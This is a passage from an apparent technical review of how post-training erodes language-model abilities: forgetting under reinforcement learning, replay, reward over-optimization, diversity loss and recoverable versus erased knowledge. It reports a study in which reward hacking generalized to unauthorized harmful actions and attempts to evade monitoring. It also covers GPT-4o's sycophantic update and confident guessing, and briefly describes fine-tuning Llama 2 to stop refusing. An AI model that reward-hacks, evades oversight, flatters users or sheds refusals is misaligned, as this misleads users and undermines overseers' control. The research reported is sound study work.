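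$$\text{attained gain}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,0)\big],\qquad \text{unrecovered loss}=\mathbb{E}_q\big[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,t)\big].$$

If the success rate on a problem goes from 20% to 80% and then back to 50%, the attained gain is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 30. The gain minus the loss is the change in pass@1.

The table shows three of their six combinations of model and task. Knights and Knaves is a type of logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

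| Model and task | Order of answers | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | In time order | 23.2% | 51.9% | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Shuffled | 26.0% | 59.4% | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | In time order | 53.2% | 71.2% | 41.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | Shuffled | 57.0% | 77.6% | 37.5 | 4.3 |
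| Qwen2.5-3B, Knights and Knaves | In time order | 51.0% | 79.6% | 54.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Knights and Knaves | Shuffled | 47.9% | 79.2% | 48.6 | 7.2 |

Training in time order produced a larger attained gain and a larger unrecovered loss in all six cases. Shuffling raised pass@64 in five, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. This is good evidence that the drift can cause forgetting. It doesn't show how much of the forgetting in a real run comes from drift, because the experiment replaced reinforcement learning with SFT. The models were also small, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters.

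Taking the best of many noisy measurements favors those that are high by chance, which inflates the gain and the loss equally. Comparisons between runs are therefore more reliable than the individual figures. Unrecovered loss can also be small even when coverage is collapsing. In the example with problems A and B, it averages only 2.5 points, although pass@64 falls by 48.

### Replaying old successes

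Shuffling isn't possible in a real run, because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored correct answers as the model produced them and mixed some into each later update as examples to imitate. They replayed answers more often from problems with a low recent success rate, and waited before replaying the same problem.

They compared this with standard reinforcement learning in eight combinations of model and task, including one with the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Cryptarithm puzzles replace the digits in a sum with letters.

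| Model and task | Pass@1: standard | Pass@1: replay | Pass@64: standard | Pass@64: replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 23.1% | 25.5% | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 34.4% | 41.3% | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 60.5% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, cryptarithms | 31.8% | 58.6% | 31.8% | 59.4% |

Replay raised pass@64 in all eight cases and reduced unrecovered loss in seven. For Qwen3-8B-Base, unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 points to 4.5. Attained gain also fell in six cases, so replay may slow some new learning, but final pass@1 was lower in only one. Standard training left coverage on mathematics and programming well below the starting model's, and replay prevented much of that decline.

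The cryptarithm result shows how a run can stall. After standard training, pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, which means the model solved each test problem either every time or never. GRPO gives a model in that state no signal, and the share of training problems that produced a signal had dropped to zero. With replay, the model recovered problems it had forgotten and continued to learn.

A KL penalty is a less precise remedy. It pulls the model towards its starting point, so it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones and can't protect anything the model learned during the run. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, it preserved most of the coverage on programming, where the starting model could already solve nearly everything in 64 tries. It did worse than replay on mathematics and didn't reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates. Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty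 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

### Losses outside the trained tasks

Replaying successes from the training task does not directly preserve abilities that the task never uses. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether open models that read images as well as text lose such abilities. Versions trained for reasoning generally did worse than the originals on tests of perception, such as recognizing what is in a picture. MiMo-VL-7B-RL was an exception, perhaps because its developers had also trained it on skills other than reasoning. The paper also reports losses in faithfulness, which usually means whether a model's output matches its source material or its actual reasoning.

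They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems alone. Its score on LISA, a test of picking out the part of an image that an instruction refers to, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. But scores rose on seven of the other eight tests, including VizWiz, which uses blind people's questions about their photographs. The model's perception had weakened in one particular skill rather than across the board.

Some apparent losses may only be problems with answer format. Vision-R1-7B, one of the released reasoning models, scored zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, although random guessing would have got some questions right. The original model scored 67.6%.

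Phan and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent these losses because it compares the old and new models only on prompts from the current task. This is probably also why it failed to protect InstructGPT's translation. Their experiments don't test the penalty by itself. The reasoning-only run had no penalty, and the run with a penalty also included general training data. That run scored about the same on LISA as a run with the same general data and no penalty (65.1 against 65.2), and lower on MMMU-Pro, a difficult test in many subjects (29.6 against 31.9). So the general data was enough to protect the LISA score without the penalty.

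The paper's method, RECAP, mixes in general data and adjusts the weight of each training objective during the run. It gives more weight to objectives whose scores are still changing or fluctuating, and less to those that have levelled off. RECAP scored 67.2 on LISA and matched the reasoning-only model on mathematics, while equal weights gave 65.2 on LISA and lower mathematics scores. But the adjustment seems too small to explain that improvement. According to the paper's formula and typical values, once the objectives have levelled off, the least stable one gets only about 6% more weight than the most stable. The benefit of adding general data is much clearer than the benefit of adjusting the weights.

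## Side effects of training on an imperfect reward

Reinforcement learning can reduce the range of problems a model solves, even when a program checks every answer correctly. When the reward comes from a learned model, long training can make answers worse while their scores keep rising. Such training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that ability tests don't detect, such as making it flatter users or give less varied answers.

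### Rising scores and falling quality

Over-optimization is expensive to measure because people would have to judge answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on this "gold" model's preferences, optimized a language model against one of them, and scored the results with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

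Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.3, quality peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats and is back at its starting level by about 403. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

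For quality to fall, the reward model usually has to overvalue something that the language model can produce more of. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model apologized more and more, and the training run collapsed. Ordinary noise in the reward can't explain the fall. If the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, choosing high-scoring answers improves quality by only half as much as the scores suggest.

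*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that training on an imperfect reward doesn't always make a model worse. For example, a reward model that adds the same number of points to every answer's correct score still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of labelled comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score achieved with each reward model. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. Picking the best of a growing number of random candidates has similarly diminishing returns. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve averages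 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2.

Their theory also implies that doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more divergence. The exact curve is uncertain because $\log M$ fitted the smallest reward model's results almost as well. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, so they didn't measure how far a real reinforcement learning run can safely go.

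DPO and similar methods don't use a separate reward model, but they also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

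Recent training runs show the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a checklist of what a good answer should contain. On a separate medical test, the checklist score rose to 72%, while a more trusted score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate points for searching a lot, adding plausible citations and using the right format. Its reward was about 0.50 when its accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

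A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) had a much larger fall, scoring 43 points lower on 320 held-out questions after GRPO training. It changed 141 answers from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, while its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The model may not have lost legal knowledge, however. The paper's title calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which suggests that the model often avoided questions it could still have answered. Requiring it to choose an answer would help to show whether it had lost knowledge or was abstaining.

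### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a tendency to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

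The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

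A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer earns more. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main reward has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from removing one change at a time, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

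The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the model had been trained to earn, so it was likely to have the same flaw as the reward. Cedar, the invented household finance model, passed its benchmark for the same reason. Some expert testers thought GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

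By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block future launches.

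The update seems to have changed the model's behaviour more than its abilities. OpenAI found no reason to withhold the model in its tests, which cover mathematics and programming, and the new system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm. But sycophancy can make answers less accurate, because a model that agrees too readily may accept a user's mistake. A test with only neutral questions would miss this.

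### Less varied answers

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. The RLHF version wrote better summaries than the SFT version, even of news articles, which neither had trained on. But when each version summarized the same post 16 times, the RLHF version's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the RLHF version close to the more varied SFT version, made the summaries worse and less varied.

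Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of output diversity through each stage of Olmo 3's post-training. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, Think and Instruct, went through the same three stages with different data. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

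| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning caused little of the loss of variety in these models. Think lost most of its variety in SFT, when it trained on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of their variety, partly because training changed them less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 93% for Think. The Think and Instruct models also trained on rewards that a program could check, so these results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a learned reward model.

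Variety fell partly because the models gave fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, about 60% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, the instruction-following test. The loss was clearest in fiction. A language model acting as judge preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but by the study's measure, 16 stories from either model amounted to about 2.6 distinct stories, compared with 6.9 from the base model.

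### Preference data and the algorithm

Both the preference data and the algorithm seem to reduce the variety of a model's answers. When two answers are equally correct, people tend to prefer the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability, according to work cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Even a reward model that matched those preferences perfectly would therefore favour conventional answers.

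Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference in the reward into near-certainty in the model's output. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. Suppose a model writes two kinds of story equally often before training, and one kind earns 0.1 more reward. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the odds become 7.4 to 1, so the favoured kind makes up 88% of the stories. That share rises to more than 99.99% with $\beta$ at 0.01.

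If the rewards were exactly equal, this ideal solution would leave the odds unchanged. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes training towards a single outcome, and that a KL penalty works against this without removing the cause. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's probability, which gives good but rare outcomes more weight.

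Training data can also have this effect without preference labels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern about a lighthouse and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The Olmo results also suggest that the data plays a role, since Think and Instruct used the same three methods but lost variety at different stages. But the two models aren't independent, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's SFT. Instruct's figure of −38 therefore reflects a partial recovery from −62.

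A model whose answers have become less varied may still be able to give a different answer when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. As training continued, the models chose that side by default and increasingly failed to choose the other side even when told to. In most of these failures, they also couldn't identify which answer expressed the other view.

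Ability had therefore fallen in practice, because a plain instruction no longer worked, but the ability hadn't disappeared. After brief retraining on identifying which answer matched which view, Llama's scores for both identifying and following the other view rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default mostly stayed the same. The retraining questions were worded much like the test prompts, which may have helped. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so released models may not lose this much ability.

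### Confidence and guessing

GPT-4's confidence became a worse guide to its accuracy after post-training. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes this as a general risk of RLHF, which skews a model's probabilities towards answers that were already likely.

Models also often fail to express doubt in words. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was a weak sign of error, with an AUC of 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, which is close to chance. The study didn't compare models before and after post-training, so it can't show whether post-training caused the problem.

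Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models state falsehoods partly because training and tests reward guessing. Suppose a model knows 700 of 1,000 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits it doesn't know the other 300, it scores 70%. If it guesses, it scores about 73% but gives about 270 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would earn about 460 points and admitting ignorance would earn 700.

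*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that many popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, give no credit for expressing uncertainty, and that the people who rate answers for RLHF often prefer confident ones. RLVR also encourages guessing if it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main benchmarks score answers, because adding a separate test for false statements would leave the incentive to guess in place.

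As with GPT-4, a model that guesses more or has a higher calibration error hasn't necessarily lost ability. It has lost some ability to judge its own answers only if its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the base model's did.

### When cheating spreads beyond the training tasks

Training tasks often contain mistakes that let a model earn the reward without doing the work, and exploiting them is called reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether reward hacking changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. They used reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were exploitable.

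The model learned to cheat in training, and then behaved badly in other situations. In simulated security tests, it took harmful actions without permission to get a higher score, and it tried to evade monitoring. The version from before this training never carried out unauthorized attacks. This is good evidence that the training caused the change, but it doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of so much extra reinforcement learning. Comparing the model with a copy trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same tasks would separate the two.

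These results show a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The model still appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving, so Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect the change with ordinary alignment tests. To detect it, evaluators need to include situations in which bad behaviour would earn a higher score.

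## Whether lost abilities are erased or only harder to bring out

A model that gives wrong answers after post-training may not have lost any knowledge. It could be ignoring part of the prompt, answering in a format the grader rejects or treating the question as a different kind of task. People first argued about this widely in 2023, when many ChatGPT users thought GPT-4 was getting worse.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

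Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported large drops in performance at recognizing prime numbers and writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI Snake Oil that the tests showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability.

In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. A model that couldn't do the task would therefore have scored 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. The March version's answers usually listed the right divisors to check, then gave a conclusion without doing the divisions.

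Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000, but accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's result if the March version could spot only the easy composites. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that checked only the last digit and called everything else prime would score about 84%. Only about 5% of the composites have no factor below 30.

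The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version usually left it out. Its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. The same thing happened when the researchers asked how many "happy" numbers a short interval contained. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1.) Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average answer shrank from about 2,160 characters to 10. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the June version was slightly more accurate than the March version, at 32.0% versus 27.0%. This suggests that GPT-4 had lost the habit of writing out its steps, but it isn't proof, because neither team reported how accurate the June version was when it did write them out.

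For the code test, the researchers submitted answers to 50 easy problems directly to LeetCode, a programming practice site. The pass rate fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, probably so that a chat window would display it properly, and LeetCode rejected the marks. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. With only 50 problems, that improvement could be chance, but programming ability clearly had not collapsed. The formatting was still a fault, since the prompt had asked for code only, and it could break software that ran the output directly.

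Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should expect this pattern because models get their capabilities from pretraining, which developers don't repeat, while cheap and frequent fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour. This is reasonable, but fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store the model's knowledge, so it could also destroy some of that knowledge.

### Mistaking one task for another

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt. Under this hypothesis, the model keeps its old abilities but tends to apply the newly trained ones. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, use a similar idea, which we can write as

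$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_c P(c\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{right}\mid c),$$

where $c$ is an ability the model might apply. Suppose a model treats a prompt as a translation task 90% of the time, and translates correctly 80% of the times it tries. Its score is 72%. After fine-tuning on summaries, it treats the same prompt as a translation task only 20% of the time. Its score falls to 16%, although it translates as well as ever when it tries.

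If this is what happened, making the prompt look less like the fine-tuning data should bring the old ability back. Most fine-tuning data is in English, so translating the prompt into another language could work. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kotha and colleagues recovered lost abilities by changing the prompt.

Sun and colleagues trained several models on one task after another. Afterwards, when they asked a model whether one sentence followed from another, it output "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a different task. For each old task, they took 100 questions that a model had stopped getting right and used an automated search to find a meaningless string of text to add to each prompt. With these strings, the models got over 90% of the questions right.

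This evidence is weaker than it seems because the search used the right answer, or the start of a correct explanation, as its target and found a separate string for each question. Some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a long enough search might push even a model that had never learned the task towards the right one. Running the same search on such a model would show how much of the recovery came from the search.

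### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

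To find out whether the facts were still stored, the researchers retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half was nearly 100% when they started with the model from step 150, and 96% with the model from the end of training. The facts were invented, so the model couldn't have worked out one half from the other and must have kept almost all of them. But the recovery took a full pass through half of the original questions, so it doesn't show that a few examples would be enough.

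They also recovered a different kind of behaviour, refusal, with ten examples. Llama 2 7B Chat at first refused every request on a test of harmful requests, but after training on ten examples that gave it an absolutely obedient persona, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. But refusing is easy to learn, so ten examples might also have taught it to a model that had never refused anything.

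Palit and colleagues offer an explanation for why facts can vanish so quickly and then come back. When the new facts all have similar kinds of answers, training on them shifts the model's internal state for many questions in the same direction, towards those answers. The old facts are still stored, but their answers lose to the new ones. In symbols, the change since the start of fine-tuning in the scores that the model gives each possible answer for an old fact $a$ is

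$$\Delta_a=c+v_a.$$

The shared part, $c$, is the average change across similar old facts, and $v_a$ is the part specific to that fact. Suppose "Boston" is the right answer and scores 9, while the best wrong answer scores 6. If the shared change adds 5 to the wrong answer, the wrong answer wins, 11 to 9. Subtracting the shared change makes Boston win again. When the researchers did this in a small model trained on invented biographies, the sudden collapse disappeared and only a slow decline remained.

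They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, by fine-tuning it on new facts about either invented people or real products. In both cases it stopped recalling many facts it had known. With invented people, its recall later recovered without any further training on the old facts, then slowly declined, but with real products it never recovered. The researchers then took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its largest component. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. This is strong evidence that the facts were still stored, even where further training never brought them back. However, the experiment covers only one pretrained model and one kind of ability.

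### Fast suppression and slow loss

A hidden ability can eventually be erased. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French, then continued training it on English alone. Its French deteriorated within the first 100 steps. When they returned to mixed text after 100 steps of English-only training, its French recovered almost at once. After 1,000 steps, only 1% of the length of pretraining, relearning French took almost as long as learning it did for a model that had never trained on it.

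That comparison model had been trained on English. A model that knows English learns French faster than an untrained one, so comparing against an untrained model would have made the French seem better preserved than it was. The step counts come from a very small model and can't be applied directly to large ones.

In a related experiment with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The time the models took to stop using the other rules was proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the time they took to lose their internal representations of those rules was proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore makes the behaviour take 3 times as long to change and the representations 9 times as long to disappear. The updates that suppress a behaviour all push in the same direction,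 while the later loss of the representations seems to come from random variation between batches, which partly cancels out. This may help explain why Joshi and colleagues' gentler settings preserved more of a model's abilities.

The models did not resume using the dropped rules when prompts contained them, even while they could still interpret those rules. So an ability can survive in a model even if no one has found a prompt that brings it out. Looking inside the model can help. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal activity. But *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse (2026)* repeats an earlier warning that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that usable knowledge remains.

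### Losses that are harder to undo

Some knowledge probably does get overwritten, especially in small models trained on a lot of text, and a better prompt can't recover it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained models of that size and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. It is unclear how close the largest commercial models are to their storage limits.

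Reinforcement learning can also make correct answers too rare to find by repeated sampling. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and saved eight versions along the way. When they spread 64 tries at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems across all eight versions, they solved about six more problems (over 19 percentage points) than when they used the final version for all 64 tries. Earlier versions had evidently found solutions that the final one rarely or never wrote.

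Their most striking figure is less convincing. On GPQA Diamond, a version of the model trained by SFT instead of GRPO got 56.1% of the questions right at some point in training but wrong at the end, compared with 40.9% for the GRPO version. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed at random would get about 90% of them right at least once in eight attempts. Much of this "forgetting" could therefore be luck.

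Shen and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning alone can't restore a skill once the model stops sampling correct answers. Worked solutions might still bring it back quickly, so even thousands of failed attempts don't prove that the skill has been erased. Most of the evidence that lost abilities survive comes from supervised fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

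### A sequence of tests

In the earlier Welsh example, a model's translation score fell from 70% to 50% after reinforcement learning. A developer could investigate the loss with the following tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The developer would need to run each test on both the earlier model and the new one. If worked examples raise the new model's score from 50% to 60% but also raise the earlier model's from 70% to 80%, the gap is still 20 points.

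| Test | If the gap closes | If the gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt and accept answers in any format | The model had changed its habits, or the grader was rejecting good answers | The model may need a stronger cue |
| Add worked examples | The ability was there but harder to bring out | The ability may be suppressed or damaged |
| Sample many answers and check each one | Correct translations had become rarer | They may be too rare to find, or gone |
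| Retrain briefly, then test on new sentences | The ability survived, or is quick to learn from scratch | The ability is probably damaged, or needs more retraining |

Leaving out the chat format altogether can help with the first test. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that begins a text, it wrote things like a medical paper's title, an account of Cinderella and some Python code, much as a base model would. Harmon and colleagues report that worked examples helped with the coding models that buried their answers in programs. They accept that their counts of answers that went from right to wrong may include cases where the knowledge is only harder to bring out.

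The final test gives the same retraining to a model that never had the skill. If the original model needs $n$ examples to get back to 70% and the comparison model needs $n_0$ to reach it, the share of the training saved is

$$\text{savings}=1-\frac{n}{n_0}.$$

If the original model needs 200 examples and the comparison model needs 20,000, the savings are 99% and most of the ability must have survived. If the original needs 18,000, the savings are only 10%, and the ability is gone for practical purposes. The comparison is necessary because a quick recovery might only mean the skill is easy to learn.

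Slow relearning isn't quite proof of erasure, though. In the grammar experiments, Luo and colleagues found that relearning became slower even while the internal representations were still intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. The choice of retraining examples also matters. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion (2025)* studied models trained to forget certain data. Retraining on 10% of that data restored performance, but the loss looked permanent in a separate experiment that retrained only on other data. A developer should therefore retrain on examples of the lost skill itself and keep the test sentences out of the retraining data.

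### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can try different prompts, worked examples and repeated sampling on most commercial models. But they usually can't run the same tests on the base model, so they don't know what the model could do before post-training. Earlier versions of the finished model may also be unavailable. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, according to AI Snake Oil.

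Some developers let customers fine-tune their models, which makes brief retraining possible, but customers don't get the parameters, so they can't inspect the model's internal activity or remove part of an update as Palit and colleagues did. A comparison model that never had the skill is the hardest to obtain, because even the developer would normally have to pretrain another model without the relevant data, which is far too expensive for a large model.

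Researchers can get much closer with open models. Olmo 3's developers have published its base model and training data, so anyone with enough computing power can run all the tests except the last. For the last test, the Hubble models are a good starting point, because the two models in each pair differ only in whether their training text included certain passages. Researchers could put both models through the same reinforcement learning, then compare how quickly each learns those passages.
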